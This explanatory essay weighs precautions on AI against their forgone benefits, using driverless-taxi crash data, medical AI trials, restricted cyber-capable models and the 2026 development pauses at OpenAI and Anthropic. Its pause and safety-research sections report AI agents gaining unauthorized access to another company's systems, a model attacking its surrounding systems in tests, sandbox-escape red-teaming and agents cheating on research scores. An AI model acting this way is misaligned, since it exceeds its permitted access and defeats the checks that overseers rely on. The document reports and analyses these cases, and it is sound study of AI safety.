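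Waymo's record on ordinary streets also can't show whether banning its cars from freeways prevents injuries or causes them. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local officials called for more control over the cars after Waymo was banned from California freeways.

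### What a year's delay costs in New York

New York City has kept Waymo off its streets. According to BGR's *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*, Governor Kathy Hochul had been interested in legalizing driverless taxis statewide but withdrew her support after labor groups and politicians objected. As in Washington, the main concern seems to have been drivers' jobs. Waymo's data allow a rough estimate of the injuries that result from keeping Waymo out.

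Suppose a delay keeps New York from having a Waymo service as large as the one in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported a Bay Area total of 53.5 million miles in its December 2025 figures and 82.4 million six months later. That is an increase of 28.9 million miles in half a year, or about 58 million a year. Across all its cities, Waymo had 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone over 271.3 million miles, or about 0.2 fewer per million. At that rate, the New York service would prevent about 12 such crashes a year. If each would have seriously injured or killed one person, a year's delay means about 12 more people seriously injured or killed.

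Waymo has claimed that its whole fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 58 million miles of driving a year would prevent about 13 such crashes. This only checks the arithmetic, because the claim rests on much the same data.

The estimate changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Serious-injury crashes per year of delay |
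|---|---|
| Original estimate | 12 |
| Human drivers in New York crash as rarely as those in Phoenix | 5 |
| Human drivers in New York crash as often as those in San Francisco | 21 |
| The service is only as large as the one in Austin | 4 |
| Waymo has only half as many serious crashes as humans in New York, instead of a twentieth | 6 |
| Only half of the taxis' miles replace human driving | 6 |

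The last assumption is especially uncertain because New Yorkers can take the subway. A taxi ride that replaces a subway trip prevents no crash and adds a car to the street. Taxis also drive empty between passengers. But at Waymo's current injury crash rate, its cars would cause more injury crashes than they prevented only if they drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

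The estimate also assumes that the cars would cope with snow, which the five cities in Waymo's data rarely have. It leaves out any injuries from blocked ambulances and any effect of the extra traffic on other drivers.

A new service wouldn't reach 58 million miles in its first year. In Los Angeles, Waymo drove 0.14 million miles without a driver in 2023 and 5 million in 2024. But a year's delay loses more than the first year's miles, because it pushes back every later year too. Suppose a service would drive 1 million miles in its first year, 10 million in its second and 58 million in its third. If it starts a year late, it will have driven 11 million miles by the end of what would have been its third year, instead of 69 million. The loss is 58 million miles, as many as in the largest year. It is smaller if the company can catch up by expanding faster.

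Twelve is small for a city of more than eight million people, mainly because the calculation assumes a small fleet. If driverless taxis covered a billion miles a year in New York, the same calculation would give about 200.

A city can also restrict driverless taxis without formally banning them. On October 1, 2026, the Minneapolis city council voted to require a human monitor in every driverless vehicle, with access to the steering and brakes. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the measure, calling it "a backdoor way of banning the technology entirely," according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). Under such a rule, the number of injuries would depend on how many cars a company still ran if it had to pay a monitor for each one.

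### Randomized trials in medicine

Medical researchers can often make a fairer comparison than traffic researchers because they can run randomized trials. They assign the AI at random, so the groups with and without it should differ in little else.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening on nearly 106,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. For half the women, software scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the riskiest images, and one read the rest. Radiologists using the software found 338 cancers, against 262 in the group that had the usual two readings, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was about the same in both groups.

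Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which are often aggressive and which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, showed 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand women.

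There were 12 percent fewer interval cancers with the AI method, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to show that the AI method was no more than 20 percent worse, and it did. It did not show that the method prevents interval cancers, and it wasn't designed to measure deaths. The best-established benefit is the time saved for radiologists, which matters most where a shortage of radiologists limits screening.

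*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and in the alert group it warned the doctor if the patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients.

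After the researchers adjusted for how long patients survived, the risk of death was 17 percent lower (interval 1 to 30 percent). Most of the benefit was among patients the software rated as high risk, who also received more intensive care. This makes the result more believable because it suggests how the alerts could have saved lives. But the interval only just excludes no effect, and a hospital that already watches its patients more closely might gain less.

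Other trials have found no benefit. In Spain, the CADILLAC trial tested software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Among 3,213 people whose earlier tests had suggested a problem, doctors found advanced growths or cancer in 34.8 percent of those examined with the software and 34.6 percent of those examined without it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use the chatbot GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored higher than either group. A British trial with 1,298 members of the public had a similar result. Chatbots given the full details of a medical scenario named a relevant condition about 95 percent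 of the time, but people who consulted them named one less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used other sources.

These trials used models that are now old, and newer ones might help people more. The results still show why a model's own test score is a poor measure of its benefit to patients, which also depends on whether doctors and patients give the model the right information and recognize a good answer.

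### Drugs designed with AI

Some of the largest hopes for AI concern new drugs, but there is much less to measure in this area. By the end of 2025, regulators had approved no drug whose discovery began with AI, though several were in clinical trials. Companies test a new drug for safety in phase 1, look for early signs that it works in phase 2 and run large comparisons in phase 3.

Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the best-known drugs developed with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of about 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial mainly tested safety, and each of its four groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily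 produce a different result.

Takeda reported in December 2025 that its psoriasis drug zasocitinib had met the main goals of two phase 3 trials. Chemists designed the drug with software that relies heavily on physics simulation, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Other candidates have failed. Recursion used AI to identify REC-994 as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, but dropped it in 2025 after longer follow-up didn't confirm the early signs of benefit.

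A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of molecules discovered with AI had succeeded in phase 1 trials, well above the usual rate. Of the roughly ten molecules that had completed phase 2, about 40 percent had succeeded, close to the usual rate. The figures suggest that AI helps chemists design safe molecules, but they don't yet show that it helps them choose effective ones.

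A fair comparison would also have to account for whether the same drug would have appeared without AI, and how much later. If AI brings a successful drug forward by two years, blocking AI would delay the drug's benefits by two years, and patients who died during the delay would never receive them. Larger claims, such as the cures that some people expect from superintelligence, are predictions and need a different kind of calculation.

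### Faster work and greater output

Economic benefits are easy to overstate because AI can speed up a task without increasing what a company produces. One of the best studies of a single task, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed more than 5,000 customer support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. With it, they resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. The least experienced workers gained the most, while the best workers gained little.

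In software, a large gain on tasks can lead to a smaller gain in what reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

Coding is only part of releasing software, because people also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. If writing code takes 36 of every 100 hours that go into a release, and programmers start writing it 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours fall to about 13. The whole release then takes about 77 hours, so the team can produce about 30 percent more releases in the same time. This is only an illustration, since more activity isn't the same as faster work, but it shows how a large gain on one task can produce a modest gain overall.

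AI doesn't always make people faster, even on individual tasks. In an experiment in early 2025, the research organization METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. This result probably doesn't hold for the better tools released since, but it shows that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

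Company surveys may not measure AI's benefits accurately. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 37 percent of companies saw any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and taxes, a share no higher than a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of large companies using AI agents widely rose from 27 to 40 percent. Companies can't observe what they would have earned without AI, so those that report an effect may be guessing. Those that report none may have passed the benefit on to customers through lower prices.

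*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the researchers found no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours. Their data end in 2024, so they can't rule out larger effects from newer systems.

The economic evidence supports the claim that AI makes some work faster, but gives much weaker support to claims about its effect on national income. If a precaution delays these gains, companies can still adopt the tools later, but nobody recovers the output lost in the meantime.

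### Which precautions remove which benefits

How strongly a benefit counts against a precaution depends on how much of that benefit the precaution would remove. A ban on AI in breast screening would remove the benefit of today's mammography software, even if work on more powerful models continued. A halt to training the most powerful models would leave that software in use, because hospitals already have it.

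| Benefit | Halt to training the most powerful models | Ban on the particular use |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer injuries with driverless taxis | Existing taxis keep running | Human drivers replace the taxis, and injuries rise |
| Less work for radiologists | Existing software stays in use | Two radiologists read every mammogram again |
| Fewer deaths with electrocardiogram alerts | Existing alerts continue | Doctors lose the warnings |
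| Faster coding | Programmers keep today's tools but wait for better ones | Programmers go back to working without AI |
| Possible new drugs | Existing candidates stay in trials, but some later ones may come more slowly | Companies search for drugs with other methods |

The middle column is based on a narrow halt. If a government limited all large purchases of computer chips, or required a license for every AI system, it could also delay a new version of the mammography software or a driverless taxi service. Anyone proposing a halt should therefore say which systems it covers and whether companies may still update the ones they have.

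A narrow halt would still forgo some benefits. Coding tools depend on the most powerful models, so programmers would probably lose more than radiologists would. A better general model might also have helped doctors where GPT-4 did not. But nobody has trained the next models yet, so a critic of a halt has to estimate how much better they would be, how soon people would benefit and how long the halt would last.

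The evidence of forgone benefits is often much more direct for a ban on a particular use of AI. A city that bans driverless taxis can be asked to account for the injuries that Waymo's data suggest they prevent, and a health service that bans AI in screening can be asked about the extra radiologists it will need. Bans on therapy chatbots or on software that advises judges about bail can likewise be assessed by measuring any benefits to patients or defendants.

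## When delay makes AI or the world more dangerous

Some of the benefits lost through precaution are safety benefits. A model that could help criminals break into a hospital's computers could also help the hospital find its weak points first, and researchers may need capable AI to learn how to control later systems. A precaution that blocks enough of this protection can increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

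### Withholding a model that finds software flaws

Attackers and defenders search for the same flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw to steal data or take over a computer unless a defender finds and fixes it first. A developer who withholds a flaw-finding model from everyone therefore stops attackers from misusing it, but also leaves in place some flaws that defenders would have found and fixed.

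In Graham and Wiener's scheme this is a risk offset, because both risks are break-ins and both fall on computer users in general. The developer can reduce the problem with staged access, which gives selected defenders the model before the public gets it. But staged access may create a risk transfer, since attackers can turn to organizations without early access.

Anthropic used staged access for Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. According to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, the company felt compelled to limit the release after the model found undetected weaknesses in some of the world's most widely used technology. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations could join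 if they met its security requirements.

*Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by May 22. Fixing them took much longer. Of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts only 97 confirmed as fixed, or about 6 percent. Most maintainers had probably had only a few weeks to respond.

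If maintainers can't keep up with the flaws they already know about, giving the model to more people would not have gotten many more fixed at first. The access limits therefore probably did little harm to open-source software. They did more harm to companies outside the program that could have used the model to check and fix their own products. Slow repairs also make a wide release more dangerous, because attackers with the same model could find flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

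OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for similar reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to give a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities first, and then extend access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

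Other users get a version that refuses more requests. When OpenAI tested whether users could trick its models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model. OpenAI concedes that the safeguards will at first hinder defenders more than it wants and will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen access to its defensive tools and publicize good results, because it sees sales of these tools as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). In September it promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. That could reduce the risk transfer to hospitals and water companies that can't afford the tools.

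AI models have already helped some defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software of one brand of router. The manufacturer's fixes blocked attacks that the team had observed. In a separate European review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed, which AI models had found. OpenAI doesn't mention Astra in either case, so these results support giving defenders capable models in general.

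In November, OpenAI offered a more specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers who test security by attacking systems with permission. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that the model found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. It also worked on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system for $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each. News outlets disagree about whether the model developed working attacks for all 948 or prepared patches for 948 possible problems.

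Counts of flaws don't show how many break-ins the fixes prevented. The Polish case is the most persuasive because attacks were already happening.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can download open-weight models, whose files are public, and remove the safeguards. The strength of this complaint depends on how far the open models lag behind the restricted ones. If the gap is only a few months, the restriction gives defenders little time to fix flaws before attackers can find them too, but keeping the best model from attackers matters much more if the gap is several years.

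### Safety research that needs capable models

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, may also benefit from capable models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic.

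The study covered ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score, saw how the other agents' methods had done and tried again.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior a method closed, averaged over several tests. The researchers chose an average that was zero if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

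For all ten behaviors, the highest-scoring method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods, which covered seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours, but the two groups worked under very different conditions.

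| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Methods tested | About 150 for each behavior | 30 in total |
| Chance to revise after a test | Yes | No |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent in model fees | $150 per person |

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't improve their ideas after seeing the results. They also point out that the best of 150 imprecise scores will partly reflect luck. They think the results support having people decide what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

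The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method, which could get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a winning method.

Behaviors with good tests are probably the easiest part of alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard for people to check. AI systems doing this research could then produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone, and a developer could wrongly conclude that its next system was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to check.

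A halt to training more powerful models would leave Claude Opus 4.8 available, so agents could continue the work that Chen and colleagues describe. But researchers could not repeat another of the team's experiments on the next generation of models. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. The early version's alignment score rose to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent that the finished model achieved after Anthropic's full training.

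Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can examine the actual system they are worried about. He therefore thinks a pause just before such a system's release would improve safety more than a pause years earlier.

An early pause doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of safety research, though. Suppose researchers would have one year with a better model before someone built superintelligence, and the model would let them work twice as fast. In that year, they would do as much research as they could do in two years at today's speed. If a one-year pause came first, they would do one year's worth during the pause and still have the fast year afterward, for a total of three years' worth.

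In this example, the pause leaves researchers worse off only if it shrinks the fast year to less than six months, which could happen if development speeds up sharply when the pause ends. That would be another risk offset, because the pause would make the same AI catastrophe more likely.

### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

Humanity faces some risk of disaster every year from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The longer people wait to build advanced AI, the more likely one of these disasters is to happen first. But the risk that the first superintelligence escapes control arises mainly during the transition to advanced AI. Waiting doesn't increase that risk by itself, and it reduces the risk if researchers use the time well.

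Suppose superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers if it didn't cause a catastrophe itself. Building it now carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and ten years of research would reduce this to 8 percent. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, humanity's chance of survival is 90 percent if people build it now and about 91 percent if they wait:

0.999¹⁰ × 0.92 ≈ 0.911

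If the other dangers carry a 1 percent risk each year, waiting lowers the chance of survival to about 83 percent:

0.99¹⁰ × 0.92 ≈ 0.832

These numbers are invented, and finding the best date takes a fuller model, such as Bostrom's. But they show why someone very worried about AI might still oppose a long delay if they think other dangers are growing quickly or that further safety research would achieve little.

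In Graham and Wiener's terms, a delay of this kind is a risk substitution, because the same people are in danger, but from a pandemic or a war instead of AI.

The argument depends on superintelligence reducing the other dangers. Bostrom suggests that it could help countries avoid war and defend people against new biological weapons. If it removed only half of the accumulating risk, there would be less reason to hurry.

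AI can also add to the accumulating risk before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom warns that somewhat weaker systems could help people make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war. He concludes that once such systems exist, any pause should be fairly short. A supporter of a pause could instead conclude from the same warning that development should stop before those systems exist.

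### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. The first pause came after its AI agents gained unauthorized access to another company's systems that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until August 28, and some smaller runs were still on hold in September.

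During this time, OpenAI isolated its riskier experiments more strictly from the internet. It also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its most capable models use tools.

OpenAI later tested whether its own models would attack surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task. Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of tests. OpenAI also credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behavior, so the pause probably explains only part of the improvement.

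OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. It estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring still needs this computing power after the delay ends and training resumes. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so users waited longer for whatever benefits the model offers.

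The second pause began in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI resumed training on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause in training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. So capable models were useful for safety work even while OpenAI had stopped training them.

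One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they didn't release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw. The pause therefore also benefited people who had never used OpenAI's products.

Outsiders have checked only some of OpenAI's security work. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found other weaknesses in its internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

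Anthropic announced in August that it had also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. These cases show that a developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks, improve its security and start again. They are much weaker evidence about a years-long or industry-wide pause, which could have side effects that don't appear within a few weeks. Bostrom lists more than a dozen such effects, including the four below.

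### Work moves to less careful developers

If the most careful developer stops, a competitor may build a dangerous system first, with fewer precautions than the careful developer would have taken. This is a risk offset, because the pause makes the disaster it was supposed to prevent more likely.

Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models became too capable to control. It withdrew the commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts, and defended the change by pointing to what could happen if one developer paused alone. That shows how seriously a leading company takes the problem, although a company that wants to keep training also has an interest in making this argument. OpenAI's pauses were too short and narrow to show whether work would move elsewhere.

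One reply is that a developer can pause safely while it is ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leading developers are at most a few months apart, so none could pause alone for long.

Many supporters of a pause want it to cover everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known, call for a government-enforced global ban on advanced AI. A ban with good inspections would leave careless developers with fewer places to work. But if some countries refused to join or cheated, development would continue where other governments had the least influence. Nick Bostrom worries that strict worldwide enforcement could eventually lead to a totalitarian government.

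### Computing power builds up

A pause might stop companies from training larger models while chip factories keep running and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. AI researchers call this buildup an overhang.

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year. Without a pause, developers would train models with two, four and then eight times today's computing power over three years, and people could learn from each model before the next one arrived. If training stopped for three years but available computing power kept growing, the first new model could use eight times today's amount.

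This is again a risk offset, since the sudden jump makes developers more likely to lose control of AI. The jump could also shorten the time researchers have to use better models to make the next ones safe. The evidence is mostly theoretical. OpenAI's largest training run resumed within weeks, too soon for much extra computing power to build up.

Supporters can reply that a pause could restrict chips and algorithms too. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips during a long pause if they couldn't use them to train larger models. Governments could then lift the pause in stages, for example by allowing models trained with twice today's computing power in the first year and four times in the second.

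A limit on chips would prevent more benefits than a narrow halt would. Governments would also find it much harder to police research into algorithms than to inspect a large data center, because a small team can do useful work with little equipment.

### Work moves to the military

Governments may refuse to accept a pause unless it exempts national security. Under such an exemption, researchers and computing power could move from companies to military projects. Bostrom expects these projects to focus more on destructive uses and to face less public oversight. He also thinks they might handle alignment less competently and make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power.

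This is largely a risk transformation, because the pause targets an accident that could kill everyone, while the shift to military work could harm people in wars or under a government that took power by force. To the extent that military developers are more careless, the shift is also a risk offset.

There is little direct evidence that a pause would cause this shift. NATO already uses OpenAI's models to protect its networks, processing up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month. This shows that military organizations want advanced AI, but that demand exists without a pause, and in this case the use is defensive.

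Bostrom concedes that an international agreement to pause all new frontier systems, with no military exemption, might avoid the problem if countries could verify it. But secret military projects would probably be harder to inspect than commercial data centers, and a country that suspected a rival of cheating might start a secret project of its own.

### A temporary pause becomes permanent

Bostrom compares ending a pause to getting into cold water. A swimmer may sincerely plan to go in but keep putting it off because the shock is immediate. Officials who had to approve the first superintelligence might likewise wait a little longer each time the date arrived.

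The people in charge might also have less reason to hurry than others. If they are mostly healthy and not very old, they can wait decades for better medicine. By the time they grow old, younger officials with the same reasons for delay may have replaced them.

The main harm of delay here is a forgone benefit that grows with time. Delay also substitutes one risk for another if other dangers keep accumulating and superintelligence would have reduced them.

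The evidence on whether pauses become prolonged is mixed. The American halt on food irradiation lasted for years, but both of OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks. OpenAI had competitors and decided for itself when to resume. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that controls the timing.

One reply is to give the pause an end date, so that governments have to agree again to extend it. Bostrom himself describes a limited version, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers were idle. But the pause could end before anyone knew how to build the next system safely. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence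 eventually.

The responses to these side effects also conflict. A strictly enforced worldwide ban does the most to keep work from moving to careless developers or secret military projects, but it is also the pause most likely to become permanent, because no developer could continue the work and pressure the others to resume.

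## How critics of present-day AI harms answer

Critics of present-day AI harms usually want limits on particular uses of AI. Measured benefits count most directly against limits of this kind, so these critics need a reason to accept losing the benefits. They may reply that the benefits are exaggerated, that they go to different people than the harms do, that the harms violate rights, or that people can get the benefits another way.

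### Whether the benefit is exaggerated

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call AI a con that makes a few companies rich. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for several kinds of automation that have little in common. The label covers software that recommends films, transcribes speech, helps set bail or writes essays, so people impressed by a chatbot may trust a program that decides who gets welfare benefits.

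This is a good reason to judge each system by its own record, for failures as well as successes. For example, a chatbot that invents facts isn't evidence against software that reads mammograms.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AI's benefits "overstated and underproven." Its *Consulting the Record* cites a review of 62 studies that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The reviewers found that serious flaws made all 62 useless to doctors.

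Another example is a model the company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AI Now reports that outside researchers found it accurate only 63 percent of the time. More exactly, given a patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Researchers have found some benefits by measuring what happened in real use, which is what the critics ask for. Driverless taxis have fewer injury crashes, mammography software saves radiologists' time, and an AI assistant helped customer support workers solve more problems per hour. The hospital alerts in Taiwan also seem to have saved lives, although that result was less certain.

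Bender and Hanna also point out that "driverless" taxis usually need help from remote drivers, according to Publishers Weekly's review of their book, *The AI Con*. That weakens claims about how much labor the taxis save, but not the crash record, which already reflects whatever help the cars received.

AI Now accepts as "indisputable" that AI could help cancer research, but adds that the most successful medical tools have not been chatbots or other language models. It objects mainly to predictions such as one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that most cancers will be gone within five to ten years. AI Now replies that a cure would need clinical testing, possibly for years.

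The need for testing makes the prediction less believable, but it doesn't make delay harmless. If every drug takes eight years to test, a drug discovered a year late still reaches patients a year late. The delay does less harm only if something else is holding the drug up, such as a shortage of trial sites.

AI Now goes too far when it claims that most rigorous research shows AI systems failing at basic tasks "in many cases." Its source, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, studies known failures. A collection of failures, like the 88 alleged false alarms, can show what goes wrong but not how often. The paper also predates the current generation of models.

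In *AI for Good*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2026) makes the more modest demand that governments require sound evidence of benefits before they adopt AI, instead of relying on vendors' promises. This puts the burden of proof on the proponent, as the Wingspread Statement does, but a government that declines to buy a product hasn't banned it. Governments also have good reason to demand evidence when they spend public money on software that people can't opt out of.

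### Whether the benefit goes to other people

A technology may do more good than harm overall and still be unfair to the people it harms. In *Artificial Power*, an AI Now report on the AI industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us." They argue that employers, landlords and governments use it against people who can't opt out, while technology companies take most of the value. In risk-risk terms, these harms are risk transfers.

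Automated welfare systems fit this description. AI Now recounts that Michigan spent $47 million on software to detect benefit fraud. The state accused more than 60,000 residents, and 70 percent of the software's findings were wrong. If that rate applied to everyone accused, the state wrongly accused about 42,000 people. Any savings went to the state, while the people it wrongly accused had to defend themselves.

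Bender and Hanna suggest asking who benefits from a technology, who is harmed and what recourse those people have, according to a Scroll.in review of their book. The question about recourse is especially useful. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can close it, but a tenant rejected because of an error in an automated background check may never find out why.

AI Now makes a much broader claim, that AI's benefits go to companies and "not to workers or the public at large." This is hard to reconcile with estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the American consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year, or roughly $500 per resident. Economists often estimate such figures by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product, so the number is very approximate. But it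 would have to be far too high for the public's benefit to be negligible.

Stanford HAI also stresses that the benefits are uneven, and a large average benefit does not help someone whom a fraud detector has falsely accused. AI Now's claim is therefore stronger for systems that institutions use on people than for tools that people choose for themselves.

Even where the distribution is unfair, a government may be able to change it without giving up the benefit. AI Now describes how, when American factories automated around the Second World War, strong unions and federal policy helped workers secure higher wages and training, and workers' share of national income held steady. Women, immigrants and workers of color did not gain as much. A city worried about taxi drivers could likewise tax driverless taxis and use the money to compensate the drivers, though a promise to do so would help them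 little unless the city kept it.

A ban can be unfair too. Critics who ask who bears the harm of a technology should also ask who would lose most from banning it, since those people may be poor, ill or badly served by the existing system.

### Whether some harms are beyond trading

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters after face recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a surveillance image of a thief. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another wrong match, and she began having contractions in custody. Bender and Hanna, who describe both cases, note that Williams and Woodruff are Black, like most people known to have been misidentified this way.

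In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger call for a complete ban on the technology because it would let governments identify people wherever they go. People who expect the police to identify them at a protest may stay home. Better software would solve the problem of errors, but its accuracy would give these people more reason to stay away.

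Critics who take this view often treat privacy and free assembly as what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called "trumps," rights that override ordinary arguments about the general good. Police then couldn't justify scanning a crowd with face recognition by showing that it caught more burglars. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using the technology.

The obvious objection to a ban is that it leaves crimes unsolved. London's Metropolitan Police credited live face recognition with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced ten false alerts, about one per 300,000 faces, but eight of them concerned Black people. These are the force's own figures, and they don't show how many of the suspects officers would have caught anyway.

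Comparisons between cities are also hard to interpret. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities*, found that violent crime fell in cities whose police adopted facial recognition. Cities that adopt it may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how well they run their police. In an earlier study (2022), Johnson and colleagues linked the technology to larger racial gaps in arrests.

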